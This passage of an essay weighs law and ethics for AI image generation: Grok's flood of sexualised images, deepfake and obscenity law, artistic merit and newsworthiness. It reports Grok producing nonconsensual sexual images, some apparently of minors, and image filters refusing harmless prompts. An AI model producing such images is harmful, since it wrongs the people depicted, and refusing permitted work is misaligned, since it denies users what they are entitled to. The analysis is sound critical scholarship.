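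The range of 41% to 65% in the class action against xAI combines two estimates of different things. The lower one comes from *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation. The reporters obtained 525,000 of the images that Grok posted from 1 to 7 January, used one AI model to find those containing women and another to judge which were sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images posted between 31 December and 8 January, or about 1.8 million, most likely sexualised women. In the nine days before Musk's post, Grok had made 311,762 images of all kinds.

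The higher estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that drew a random sample of 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, an AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 as sexualised. Applying that share to a total of 4.6 million images gives just over three million. The CCDH included men and children and counted anyone in underwear or swimwear, so its figure should be higher. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) examined a separate set of more than 20,000 images and found that 53% showed people in minimal attire, and that 81% of those people appeared to be women.

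The estimate for children is less certain. The CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and scaled that up to an estimate of 23,338. With so few cases, sampling error gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes about age add further uncertainty. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok generated at least 23,000 CSAM images. That overstates the evidence, because the CCDH's figure is a midpoint, not a minimum, and its definition of a sexualised image is wider than many legal definitions of CSAM.

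These numbers don't measure consent. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that the CCDH did not look at the original photographs or the prompts. Some of the pictures may show people who had agreed, or people who don't exist. One woman replied "Immediately delete this" to a picture of herself, and protests like hers on X leave no doubt that many people were wronged, though the number is unknown.

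X first restricted image generation on its platform to paying users, on 8 or 9 January, depending on the report. On 14 January, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying users, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account on X then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The restrictions didn't cover Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual pictures in private.

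Deleting what Grok had already posted was harder. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 images of children were still publicly accessible on X. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* adds that images stayed available at their direct web addresses even after X removed the posts. The new blocks were also unreliable. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites findings reported by Reuters that Grok still sexualised people even when users said the subjects had not consented.

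Some governments acted within weeks. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, India sent X a formal notice and French prosecutors opened a criminal investigation, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*. Ofcom (2026), the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. By October it was deciding whether X had broken its duties on illegal content. If it finds grounds to think so, it will first issue a provisional notice and let X respond, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*. In September, Ofcom (2026) also warned technology firms that they had only weeks to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

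The European Commission's investigation of X was still open in early December 2026, when an EU ban on AI nudification tools took effect. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another ban. Under the Digital Services Act, very large platforms must already assess and reduce the risks of their services, but none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok, and one classed the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item". Her criticism of the enforcement is fair, but a duty to manage risks doesn't ban a product. The Act also applies to platforms, and many nudification tools are separate apps with no social network attached.

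### Punishing the maker, the sharer or the supplier

Lawmakers have to choose which of these people to punish, and they disagree along roughly the same lines as the philosophers. The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, punishes sharing by making it a federal crime to knowingly publish a "digital forgery", meaning a computer-made intimate picture of an identifiable person that a reasonable viewer couldn't tell from a real one. If the person pictured is an adult, prosecutors must show that she did not consent, that she had not voluntarily exposed what the picture shows in a public or commercial setting, and that the publisher intended harm or caused it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the picture shows a minor. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such pictures within 48 hours of a valid request.

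The prosecution must also show that what the picture depicts is "not a matter of public concern". This protects some uses of authentic pictures, such as one that proves a politician lied, but it is hard to apply to forgeries. A forged picture proves nothing about its subject, so any public concern would have to come from the maker's message. A crude sexual cartoon of a president doesn't need the exception, since nobody would take it for a photograph. The exception matters mainly for realistic sexual pictures with a political message, and the Act doesn't explain how courts should treat them.

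Much of what Grok produced falls outside the Act. Under American law, an intimate picture must show nudity, sexual conduct or sexual fluids, so an ordinary bikini picture doesn't count, however humiliating it is. The Act also doesn't make it a crime to make a picture without publishing it. And because Grok posted its pictures automatically, prosecutors would have to prove that xAI knew what its chatbot was publishing to convict the company.

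England and Wales also punish people for making these pictures. Sharing a faked intimate photograph without consent has been an offence there since January 2024, and creating or requesting one has been an offence since February 2026. Without the offence of requesting, a user might claim that the software had made the picture. The prosecution doesn't have to prove an intention to humiliate or any actual harm, only that the defendant acted intentionally and without consent or a reasonable belief in it. Someone charged with creating a picture can plead a reasonable excuse. The law covers pictures of people in underwear, but it is less clear whether it covers pictures of people in bikinis. Öhman's secret filmmaker would be breaking the law in London, though the police would be unlikely to find out. Creating or requesting a pencil drawing is not an offence under these rules, because a drawing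 doesn't look like a photograph.

A Minnesota law in force since 1 August 2026 lets the state's attorney general seek up to $500,000 from a company each time it allows someone to use its service to nudify a person. The legislature passed the law almost unanimously.

| Law | Making a picture | Sharing it | Supplying the tool | What the defendant must have known or intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act | No | Yes | No, but platforms must remove pictures on request | Knowing publication, plus harm that was intended or caused |
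| English intimate-image offences | Yes, and requesting one | Yes | No | An intentional act, without a reasonable belief in consent |
| Minnesota nudification law | No | No | Yes | Nothing |

### xAI's challenge to the Minnesota law

xAI sued in July 2026. According to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026), the company calls the law an overbroad ban on speech that violates the First Amendment. It says that the state could treat pictures of shirtless men, harmless swimwear and satire as violations, and gives the example of a generated picture that turns two American politicians, J.B. Pritzker and Chris Christie, into sumo wrestlers. It also calculates that a company whose users made 100,000 such pictures could owe $50 billion. That sum assumes the maximum penalty every time, which a court need not impose. xAI adds that it already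 forbids sexualised pictures of people who have not consented.

The company's best argument may be against strict liability, which lets the state penalise a company without proving that it knew about the picture or was careless. *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment* (Kosseff, 2026) describes the law as one of strict liability. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected strict liability for booksellers in *Smith v. California* (1959), after Los Angeles had punished a bookseller for stocking an obscene book without having to prove that he knew what was in it. The Court reasoned that a bookseller facing that risk would stock only books he had inspected, and the public would lose access to many lawful ones. An image provider facing $500,000 per mistake would have a similar incentive to refuse requests for life drawing, swimwear advertising and medical illustration.

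Minnesota can reply that a bookseller only stocks what others have written, while an image model makes the picture to order. The provider is the only party that can stop the picture from being made, and it can check every request automatically. If making the picture wrongs someone, a law against sharing it applies too late. Requiring proof of knowledge could also reward a company for not looking. Grok's safety team reportedly had only two or three people for most of 2025.

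These arguments support holding suppliers liable, but they don't show that liability should apply regardless of the company's state of mind. Minnesota could require proof that the company knew of the risk and ignored it. That would protect a provider whose sensible checks missed a disguised request, but hardly one whose model undresses a person in a picture after the user has said that the person doesn't consent.

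Judge Donovan Frank has refused twice to block the law while the case continues, once in late July and again on 4 September. In the September ruling he wrote that xAI had not shown irreparable harm and that the balance of harms tipped "steeply in favor of the State". Those grounds leave the constitutional questions open. The law is now before the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota. Kosseff thinks its review may settle what state of mind the First Amendment requires before an AI company can be liable.

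### A sliding scale from a German novel

These laws cover realistic sexual pictures but not most others, including drawings and private scenes that aren't sexual. In 2007 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court set out a more graduated test in a case about *Esra*, a novel by Maxim Biller. Biller's former partner and her mother were recognisable in two of the characters, partly because the book mentioned prizes they had won. The novel described the couple's sex life and the life-threatening illness of the partner's child.

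The Court started by presuming that a novel is fiction, so a person being recognisable in it isn't enough to ban it. It held that the intrusion is more serious the more closely a character matches a real person, and that an author has to fictionalise more the more the story touches specially protected parts of life, above all sex. Biller's former partner won because she did not have to accept readers wondering whether the sex scenes had really happened. Her mother had a weaker complaint because the novel, though it portrayed the mother harshly, didn't expose her intimate life in the same way. Three of the eight judges dissented, and two of them objected to judging a novel by how far it departs from reality.

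Before it can apply to generated pictures, the test should be changed to count a photorealistic style as closeness to the real person. As Bátori argued, viewers tend to presume that a photograph is not invented, whereas readers presume that a novel is. An artist can therefore fictionalise by changing the style as well as the face, the name or the setting. An "AI-generated" caption should count for rather little, since it can easily be lost.

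If someone asks for a cartoon of a prime minister in armour leading an army against the opposition, an image model should draw it. The face has to be recognisable for the cartoon to work, but the drawing style and the absurd battle make it clearly fictional, and nothing about the scene is intimate.

An image model should decline to make a photorealistic picture of the same prime minister weeping in a hospital bed, because illness is a private matter and viewers couldn't tell from the picture that the scene is invented. The model could still make a cartoon of the scene, or a photorealistic picture of an imaginary prime minister. Political deepfake laws are concerned with plans to deceive voters, but the model should decline even if nobody has such a plan.

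A graphic memoirist who wants to show herself in bed with a former partner is close to Biller's position. She has a real claim to tell her own story, and making her leave out every lover would be unreasonable. But she can change the partner's face, job and home town so that his colleagues won't recognize him. A model can draw the bedroom scene with an invented face, but it should refuse if she uploads his photograph and asks for a faithful likeness.

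The last request is for a nude picture of a classmate, made from her school photograph. Closeness and intimacy are both at their maximum, and the picture would be acceptable only if it no longer showed her. If she is a minor, the rule against sexual pictures of children also applies, and fictionalising the picture would not make it acceptable.

The Court's special protection for sex is open to challenge. Räsänen (2026), in *OnlyFans and Deep Fake Porn*, argues that people who accept online sex work can't consistently regard pornographic deepfakes as worse than other deepfakes made without consent, because they already treat sex like any other activity when it is sold. One answer is that people may value controlling something more than keeping it hidden. A woman who sells sexual pictures decides what to show, to whom and for how much, and a deepfake takes those decisions away from her. Many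 people care more about controlling sexual pictures of themselves than about whether a stranger can make a picture of them at a bus stop. Räsänen's argument does show, though, that disgust at pornography is a poor reason for treating these fakes as worse.

A model can check some of this before it makes the picture. The prompt usually includes the style and the subject, and an uploaded photograph probably means a real person is involved. The memoirist's case is harder if she describes her former partner in words, because the provider would not know that he exists, even though people who know him might recognise him immediately.

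### Asking first, or letting people opt out

The simplest rule would be to require consent for every picture of a real person. That would have prevented the worst of the Grok episode, but it would also let politicians block cartoons of themselves. In March 2025, OpenAI chose instead to allow pictures of public figures unless they opted out. Its head of model behaviour at the time explained on her blog, reservoirsamples, that the company didn't want to judge who was "important enough" for special treatment, so it opened the opt-out list to anyone its models could depict.

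An opt-out list avoids arguments about whether a local councillor or a minor influencer is a public figure. It also suits requests made by name, because the people whose faces a model has learned from its training data tend to be well known. But the person depicted has to know that the list exists and apply to each provider separately. The list does little for private people, whose pictures mostly reach a model as uploads. And a politician who opts out can block fair cartoons as well as cruel fakes.

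Making a fake sexual image of someone without their consent is no less wrong when the person is famous. Grok sexualised people including Taylor Swift, Kamala Harris and Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister. When a fake pornographic video of the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub spread online, strangers messaged her asking what she charged for sex, and she later said she had begun to censor herself. A public role gives others a reason to comment on what someone does in it, but not to invent a sex life for them, and nobody should have to join an opt-out list to prevent that.

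The rule should depend more on what the picture shows than on how famous the person is. Intimate pictures should require the consent of anyone shown in them, famous or not. Cartoons and other plainly invented scenes about someone's public conduct shouldn't require consent, and an opt-out shouldn't block them. An opt-out makes most sense for pictures in between, such as a realistic picture of an actor eating lunch, where the harm is small but the user rarely needs that particular face.

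Consent is hard to check, however. A user can tick a box claiming that a photograph shows himself or a willing friend. The provider could ask for a live selfie and compare the faces, but that would mean collecting face data from honest users, and it wouldn't show whether a friend had agreed. A provider that can't verify consent therefore has good reason to refuse all sexual edits of uploaded photographs. Refusing prevents some consenting adults from making pictures they are entitled to make, which is a real loss but a much smaller one than having a fake nude of oneself made public without consent.

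The dead can't consent or opt out. De Ruiter would ask their next of kin. Salvador Dalí left no surviving relatives, so the makers of a talking Dalí for a Florida museum got permission from the Dalí Foundation. Story and Jenkins think that how wrong it is to make a pornographic deepfake of a dead person depends on how long ago the person died. Robin Williams left instructions in his will, which forbids commercial use of his voice and image until 25 years after his death.

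## Artistic merit as a test

A picture that wrongs nobody in particular can still disgust people, and its defenders usually argue that it is art. English courts have punished obscenity since 1727, when one convicted the bookseller Edmund Curll over a mildly pornographic book about a nun, according to Index on Censorship's *Obscene publications offences explained* (2020). The United States, Canada and England now all give art some protection from prosecution for obscenity or child pornography, but their judges differ in whether they consider the merit of the finished work, the purpose of the person who made or kept it, or the risk of harm from its use. These criteria can conflict, since a sincere student's clumsy painting has a good purpose but little merit, and artistic merit makes a terrorist group's recruiting poster more dangerous.

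### The American, Canadian and English tests

American prosecutors in obscenity cases once had to show that a work was "utterly without redeeming social value", which the U.S. Supreme Court came to regard as almost impossible. In 1973, *Miller v. California* replaced that requirement with a three-part test. A work is obscene only if, taken as a whole, it appeals to a prurient interest in sex, it shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Jurors may apply local standards when they decide what is prurient or offensive.

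In *Pope v. Illinois* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court held that jurors in obscenity cases may not use community standards to decide whether a work has serious value. Detectives in Rockford, Illinois, had bought magazines from two attendants at adult bookshops, and the trial judges told jurors to apply the standards of ordinary adults across the state. The Supreme Court reasoned that a work's value doesn't depend on how many people in a community like it. Jurors should decide whether a reasonable person would find serious value in the work, and a reasonable person can hold a minority view. The Court sent the case back to the Illinois court, which could uphold the convictions if no rational juror could have found value in the magazines.

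Justice Scalia accepted the new standard as a reading of *Miller* but thought nobody could apply it objectively, since accomplished people had found literature in Dada and art in a copy of a soup can. Justice Blackmun was more hopeful. He read the standard to mean that a work may be protected even if only a minority of reasonable people see value in it. That reading helps the avant-garde, but it leaves open how small the minority can be.

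The Supreme Court of Canada faced a similar problem in *R. v. Sharpe* (2001), the case of John Robin Sharpe, a man charged with possessing child pornography. The law at the time gave a defence to material with "artistic merit". Chief Justice McLachlin read the phrase as covering anything that people may reasonably view as art, however crude. She reasoned that if it meant quality, students, inept artists and artists who break with convention could go to prison for work that a better or more fashionable artist could safely make.

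To decide what counts as art, a trial judge can consider the maker's intention, the work's form and content, its links with artistic traditions, expert opinion, and how the maker produced and displayed it. The defendant must point to some evidence, generally more than a bare assertion that he meant to make art. The prosecution must then disprove the defence beyond reasonable doubt. The Supreme Court of Canada refused to add a condition that the work pose no risk to children, because most material covered by the law poses some risk, so the defence would have protected almost nothing.

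In the trial that followed, the main issue was artistic merit, on which experts disagreed, the trial judge recalled in an account published by CIAJ (2002), a Canadian legal institute. He acquitted Sharpe over his stories, finding that they had artistic merit and did not advocate a crime, but convicted him over pictures, according to *INDEPTH*, a background report by the broadcaster CBC.

Parliament replaced the defence in 2005. The accused's act must now have a legitimate purpose related to art, science, medicine, education or the administration of justice, and it must not pose an undue risk of harm to anyone under 18. The Supreme Court of Canada explained the new defence in *R. v. Katigbak* (2011). Robert Katigbak had collected child pornography for seven years, during which the law changed. He said he was preparing an exhibition that would present exploitation from the child's point of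 view. The trial judge believed him and acquitted him, the Ontario Court of Appeal convicted him, and the Supreme Court ordered a new trial.

Katigbak's reasons made no difference under the old defence, because the material itself had no artistic merit. The new defence required a sincere purpose and a connection between the collecting and the exhibition that a reasonable person could see. He had never found a venue, and he admitted that he kept collecting after it had become repetitive. He had also written in a notebook that a show on the subject could not display such pictures, which makes the connection harder to see.

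Even a legitimate purpose fails as a defence if the risk to children is undue. The Supreme Court of Canada defined an undue risk as a significant risk of harm that a court can establish objectively, rather than something that offends the community's morals. Two of the nine judges wanted to exclude the harms found in every case of possession, since counting them might mean that the defence always failed. The majority counted every risk and held that whether the risk was undue depends on the facts of each case.

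Under English law, a prosecutor must first prove that an article tends to "deprave and corrupt" the people likely to see it, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Obscene Publications*. Only then does the defence have to prove that publishing it was for the public good. *Obscene Publications Act 1959, Section 4* lists science, literature, art, learning, and other objects of general concern as interests that can justify publication. The list for films leaves out science and general concern. Jurors normally decide without expert help whether an article tends to deprave, but both sides can call experts on its merits. A publisher can therefore concede that a work does some harm and still win if its value is great enough.

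| Test | Merit of the result | Purpose of the maker or holder | Risk of the use | Who has to prove what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, since 1973 | Yes: serious value | Not directly | No | The prosecution proves that value is lacking |
| Canada, 2001 to 2005 | Only whether it is art at all | As evidence | No | The accused points to evidence; the prosecution disproves it |
| Canada, since 2005 | No | Yes: sincere, and connected to what the person did | Yes, to minors | The accused points to evidence; the prosecution disproves either requirement |
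| England and Wales | Yes, as part of the public good | Not directly | Yes, to the likely audience | The prosecution proves the harmful tendency; the defence proves the public good |

### A painting in the manner of Goya

Goya's *Disasters of War*, a series of 82 etchings about the Peninsular War and its aftermath, includes images of mutilated corpses tied to trees. Suppose a user asks an image model for a painting in the same style, with the hacked bodies of invented soldiers hanging from a branch, and says it is for an anti-war exhibition. A filter that scores gore would probably flag the request, though it is lawful in all three countries.

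American obscenity law doesn't apply to the painting because *Miller* covers only sexual conduct, so the painter doesn't need to prove merit. If a provider applied the same value requirement in its own rules on violence, the painting would still pass easily. *Miller* protects serious political value as well as artistic value, so even a badly painted work could qualify as a protest against war.

The Canadian defences don't strictly apply either, since they belong to the law on child pornography. Under the standard in *Sharpe*, a painting that follows a two-hundred-year-old tradition of war art is plainly art. Under the present standard, its purpose is artistic and it suits that purpose, which leaves the question of risk. A painted scene with no real victim poses little risk, at least to the minors the law is meant to protect. A provider that also wanted to protect adults would have to consider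 how else someone could use the picture.

Only the English Act could apply directly to the painting, because it isn't limited to sexual material. The Crown Prosecution Service advises caution with non-sexual works but says prosecutors can bring a case over material that shows or encourages serious crimes, since some of it may glorify them or invite imitation. A painting that makes killing look dreadful has roughly the opposite tendency, so the case should fail before the court considers the public good. If the court did have to consider it, an art historian could testify about Goya. The outcome might also matter to the provider, because sending an article electronically to one person can count as publishing it.

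### Judging a picture before it exists

The painting passes every test, but courts apply these tests under conditions that an image model doesn't share. They judge a finished work, often as a whole, knowing something about the maker and having heard evidence from both sides. Some of these differences are more serious than others, so a model may still be able to apply a merit test.

A provider can generate a picture and inspect it before releasing it, as OpenAI already does, so it matters little that the work doesn't exist when the user types the prompt. This wouldn't be acceptable for sexual pictures of children, where making the picture is already a crime, but a violent painting harms nobody while it sits unseen on a server. The greater difficulty is that most of the skill in the finished picture comes from the model. A user can easily add "as a Spanish etching" to any prompt, so a fine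 composition is poor evidence of an artistic aim. As models improve, nearly everything they make will look accomplished.

A single picture may also mislead about the work it belongs to. The third plate of the *Disasters*, called *Lo mismo* ("The same"), shows a Spaniard about to bring an axe down on a soldier. By itself it could pass for a celebration of killing the French. But in the plate before it, French soldiers aim their guns at poorly armed Spaniards, and the title equates the brutality of the two sides. An American juror would consider the work as a whole. English law is stricter, because one obscene item is enough to condemn an article made up of several distinct items. A model asked for the axe scene alone has less context than either court, unless the user describes the series or uploads the other plates.

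How much the artist's anonymity matters depends on the test. American jurors mainly consider the work, and the Supreme Court of Canada thought the maker's intention relevant but unlikely to be conclusive. Canada's present defence requires a sincere purpose, which a model can't reliably establish. But a model can check the other half of that requirement, whether the act fits the stated purpose. A painted scene of hanging soldiers fits an anti-war exhibition. If the user then asks for the same scene as a phone photograph, with the name of a real village and today's date, the request no longer fits, and the model can detect this without determining whether the user is lying.

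The hardest problem is the lack of evidence. The judge at Katigbak's trial had his notebooks, a colleague's testimony and his own answers under questioning, and the Ontario judges still had serious reservations about her finding. In *Miller*, the justices relied on independent review by appeal courts to correct mistakes. When a model refuses a prompt, the user usually has no hearing and no picture for a critic to defend. But a refusal needs less justification than a prison sentence, and a provider could let artists appeal to a human reviewer and submit the rest of the project.

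Someone more optimistic about models could point out that they have access to much of the evidence Canadian judges considered under *Sharpe*. A model that can read pictures can assess composition and recognise genres, and the conversation may show that the user has spent an hour planning a series of war paintings. It can also prompt the user to explain what the picture is for. Since the standard in *Sharpe* requires only recognising art, not ranking it, a model could probably apply it reasonably well. This reply doesn't make the American standard of serious value workable. If Scalia was right that accomplished people disagree about the soup can, there may be no correct answer for a better model to find.

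### Established taste and blocked artists

Tests of quality tend to favour the kind of art that people already admire. Goya died in 1828 and nobody published the *Disasters* as a series until 1863, so for decades the plates had no public reputation to protect them. Adobe's policy on violence and gore illustrates the problem. It applies to what users publish on Adobe's services, not to what its models generate, and states that "context is paramount". Its exception for fine art covers sculptures, paintings and photographs "featured in museums, educational materials, textbooks, historical materials, etc." Goya's prints clearly qualify, but a new picture in the same manner by an unknown artist may not, unless a reviewer interprets "etc." broadly.

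A model could have the same bias for a different reason. It has presumably seen far more pictures in Goya's style than in any style invented last month, so it would recognise an imitation more readily than an original. The low threshold in *Sharpe* reduces this bias, but only by protecting nearly everything. That is acceptable if the complaint is about taste, but far too permissive if someone could get hurt.

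Some of Adobe's users say that filters already get in their way. *More specific feedback needed when generative AI prompts violate User Guidelines* (2024), a thread on the company's forum, opened with a complaint from a user who wanted a new background for a picture of the actor Mark Proksch. The tool had rejected more than half of the user's prompts, including "Prison bars", "VHS tapes" and "Movie Poster". The user couldn't paste the full guidelines into the complaint because the forum blocked some of the words in them. In 2025 another user, who described their work as about inclusion and love, complained that the tool rejected the word "chest". A third argued that the guidelines would have kept Botticelli from making *The Birth of Venus* and that they treat any anti-war art that shows violence as promoting it.

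These few complaints from annoyed users can't show how often artists run into filters, and the remark about anti-war art is one user's reading of the rules, not a report of a refused painting. But the rejected prompts do suggest that a merit test would have helped little. People who asked for harmless pictures, such as a pile of VHS tapes, needed a filter that recognised harmless requests and told them what it objected to. A merit test would have required them to defend the artistic value of those pictures.

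### Offence and injury

Artistic merit is a good answer to the complaint that a picture is offensive. Index on Censorship describes obscenity law as protecting "public morals", and much of the objection to a gruesome or sexual picture is that it shows such things for no good reason. A serious work about war has a good reason, and the horror may be necessary to it. People who still dislike the picture can usually look away, and a provider can help them with a warning, so even a mistaken judgement about merit does them little harm.

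A person injured by an image has a different complaint. Suppose the user uploads a photograph of a living soldier and asks for his face on one of the hanging corpses. The painting is as good as before and may have the same political message, but the soldier could reasonably take it as a threat, and its quality would not make him less frightened. He bears the harm of a picture that benefits its viewers. Skill can even make an injury worse, since a better fake nude of a classmate is more convincing and probably more humiliating.

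In *Sharpe*, the judges let artistic merit outweigh a general risk of harm to children, but they did not excuse an injury to a particular child. Parliament later narrowed the artistic merit defence. Under current Canadian law, an artistic purpose is still legitimate when the risk to children is undue, but it is no longer a defence. The same rule makes sense for other injuries.

Artists such as the graphic memoirist have some claim to use real people as material, which can justify a slight intrusion. But that claim comes from their need for the subject and doesn't grow with their talent. In the *Esra* case, too, changing the character more would have helped Biller against his former partner, but writing better would not have.

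A provider should therefore decide whether a picture would injure anyone before it considers artistic merit. A picture of the invented soldiers on Goya's tree could only offend people, so the model can paint it without first judging whether it will be good.

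## News value and the documentary look

News photographs often show real people suffering, usually without their consent. Editors argue that the public has a legitimate interest in knowing what happened, which lawyers call newsworthiness, and seldom defend the pictures as art. Courts and social media companies developed the newsworthiness defence for photographs and recordings of real events. A generated picture can look the same as a news photograph, but most of the reasons for protecting the photograph don't apply to it.

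### Newsworthiness in court

On 24 June 1990 a car left a California highway and landed upside down in a ditch, with Ruth Shulman pinned underneath. A television cameraman who had come with the rescue helicopter filmed her, and the flight nurse's microphone recorded her saying "I just want to die". Three months later Shulman, now paraplegic and still in hospital, learned from her son that their accident was on television. Nobody had asked either of them for permission, and they sued the producers.

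One of the claims in *Shulman v. Group W Productions, Inc.* (1998) was for publishing private facts. Under the California Supreme Court's test, such a claim succeeds only if the disclosure would offend a reasonable person and the facts are not of legitimate public concern. The court saw problems with defining news as whatever interests people, because publishers rarely print anything else and would nearly always win, and with defining it as whatever ought to interest people, because judges would then be making editorial decisions. It decided that when a private person is caught up in a newsworthy event, the media may publish facts that are logically related to the event, unless the intrusion is greatly out of proportion to their relevance.

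Shulman lost this claim because her fear and confusion showed what the nurse had to cope with, and the judges refused to consider whether the programme could have been made without them. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press notes that two dissenting justices would have let a jury decide. The Shulmans could still sue over the filming inside the helicopter, and Ruth over the recording of her conversations with the nurse, because a recording's news value doesn't justify every way of obtaining it.

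Terry Bollea, the wrestler known as Hulk Hogan, did better in *Bollea v. Gawker* (2016). The website Gawker had published excerpts from a secretly made video of him having sex with a friend's wife, and argued that he had made his sex life a public subject by talking about it. In 2014 a Florida appeal court lifted an injunction against Gawker, reasoning that the excerpts were linked to a matter of public concern. The jury disagreed and awarded Bollea $140 million. Gawker went bankrupt and settled, so no higher court reviewed the verdict. Perhaps the jurors thought the public had a legitimate interest in hearing about the affair but not in watching it.

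Katie Hill, a former member of Congress from California, had less success when she sued the Daily Mail for publishing intimate photographs of her without her consent. The California law she sued under prohibits distributing such pictures but makes an exception for matters of public concern. In 2021 a Los Angeles judge dismissed her claim against the newspaper. One photograph reportedly showed Hill with a campaign worker she had had a relationship with, and the judge thought the pictures bore on her character and fitness for office. Hill objected that the newspaper could have described them in words. The judge answered, much as in *Shulman*, that a picture can be of public concern even if its contents could have been reported another way.

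These decisions aren't entirely consistent, but the recordings were authentic in all three cases. Voters would have learned nothing about Hill from faked photographs.

### Facebook and the napalm photograph

In September 2016 Facebook removed "The Terror of War", a 1972 photograph of nine-year-old Phan Thi Kim Phuc running naked down a road in South Vietnam after a napalm attack. A Norwegian writer had posted it, and when Norway's prime minister did the same, Facebook deleted her copy too. Facebook's rule against child nudity had no exception for historical photographs. The company restored the picture after an international outcry.

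The following month Facebook announced that it would leave up "newsworthy" posts even if they broke its rules. Fortune (2016) noted that it remained unclear how Facebook would decide what was newsworthy. *Our approach to newsworthy content*, a policy page from Facebook's parent company, Meta, now outlines the process. Reviewers weigh the public interest against the risk of harm. They consider whether a post reveals an imminent threat to public safety or contributes to a political debate, and whether the country is at war, is holding an election or has a free press. They may add a warning screen or restrict a post to adults. No one's posts automatically count as newsworthy, including politicians', although politicians received 20 of the 44 allowances that Meta documented in the year to June 2025.

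Several of Meta's published examples involve evidence. Meta allowed a video from Ukraine's defence ministry that briefly shows a charred body, because the video documented an armed conflict. It also allowed a video of soldiers beating and mocking Armenian prisoners of war. Meta normally removes footage that identifies prisoners, but this video could support legal proceedings over the abuse. The company's Oversight Board agreed with the decision.

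### Why evidence matters

The photograph of Kim Phuc deserved an exception because it showed what napalm had done to a particular child on a particular day. A generated picture of a naked, burned girl might upset viewers just as much, but it could not show that an attack had taken place.

The news value of a photograph excuses the intrusion on the people shown and the shock to viewers, because the public can see from the picture that something happened. This doesn't transfer unchanged to generated pictures, mainly because they lack the link to a real scene that, as Bátori noted, viewers expect of a photograph. The World Press Photo contest requires that link by defining a photograph as something that "captures light on a sensor or film", according to AI Directory. Anyone who wants to publish a disturbing generated picture therefore needs some other justification.

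One might object that newsworthiness covers much more than evidence. The judges in *Shulman* extended it to publications for education and amusement, and Meta made an allowance for a Brazilian politician's post that included a clip with nudity from a fiction film, because the post criticised the government's neglect of cinema. Newspapers also regularly print courtroom sketches, which aren't photographs.

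Generated pictures can therefore have news value as illustrations, but an illustration rarely needs to show a particular real person. The *Shulman* opinion discusses an older case in which the Ladies' Home Journal used a photograph of a real couple embracing to illustrate the "wrong" kind of love, based entirely on sexual attraction. The court held that the public's interest in the subject did not require that couple's likeness. It later held that publishing the photograph by itself was lawful, although one judge objected, pointing out that a publisher could hire models. Today a magazine could generate a couple who don't exist and embarrass nobody. The value of an illustration is therefore a good reason to generate invented people, but not to use a real face or make the result look like a press photograph.

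Photographs can mislead too. Photographers choose the frame and the moment, and some stage the scene. *The ethics of using AI imagery* (Hann, 2025) reports that the researcher Arsenii Alenichev prefers to speak of "truthfulness" in pictures, since absolute truth may be impossible. But even a misleading photograph was taken at a real place and time, so other photographs, witnesses or the camera's original file may expose the deception. Often someone can establish what was outside the frame, which is impossible for a generated scene because nothing was there.

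### Testimony and hidden identities

Hann describes a project in which artists worked with refugees to reconstruct the refugees' experiences in AI-generated images. The evidence is the refugee's account, and the picture helps other people imagine it. The refugee can also correct the picture, so there is a good case that a labelled reconstruction of testimony is legitimate.

A photorealistic picture based on testimony can still get details wrong. A witness may remember that soldiers took her brother away but not what they were wearing. She can leave the uniforms out when she tells the story, but a photorealistic picture has to show some uniform, and viewers may take it as part of her testimony and blame the wrong army. A loose sketch can leave the uniform vague, so it is closer to what she said.

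Calling a scene a re-enactment isn't always enough. The United Nations took down a video with AI "re-enactments" of sexual violence in conflict after the Guardian asked about it, according to PetaPixel's *Aid Agencies Are Using AI Images Instead of Real Photos* (2025).

Amnesty International had a different reason for using generated pictures. In spring 2023 its Norwegian branch posted three of them to mark two years since police violence against protesters in Colombia. One showed a screaming girl with a Colombian flag being held by riot police, according to PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo. Each picture carried a small note identifying it as an AI-generated illustration. Amnesty told Gizmodo that real photographs would have exposed protesters to reprisals, and that many of the abuses took place in darkness after security forces cut the electricity. It had also consulted partner organisations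 in Colombia.

Sam Gregory, who leads the video-focused human rights network WITNESS, replied that activists around the world already struggle to prove that their footage is real. If a famous human rights organisation uses synthetic pictures of abuse, governments can more easily call authentic ones fake. Amnesty withdrew the images. One of its directors said they had distracted from the victims' calls for justice, according to Australian Photography's *Amnesty deletes AI images following global backlash*.

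Amnesty was right not to show the protesters' faces, but its reasons don't explain why the pictures had to resemble photographs. The organisation said it had used vivid colours and a more artistic style to set them apart from photographs. Critics evidently didn't think this went far enough, and a charcoal drawing would have protected the same people. The label probably kept most viewers from being deceived, but it couldn't address Gregory's worry about other activists, whose real videos carry no such label. His objection rests on a plausible risk, though, since nobody has shown that these three pictures helped a government to deny anything.

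### Charities' pictures of suffering

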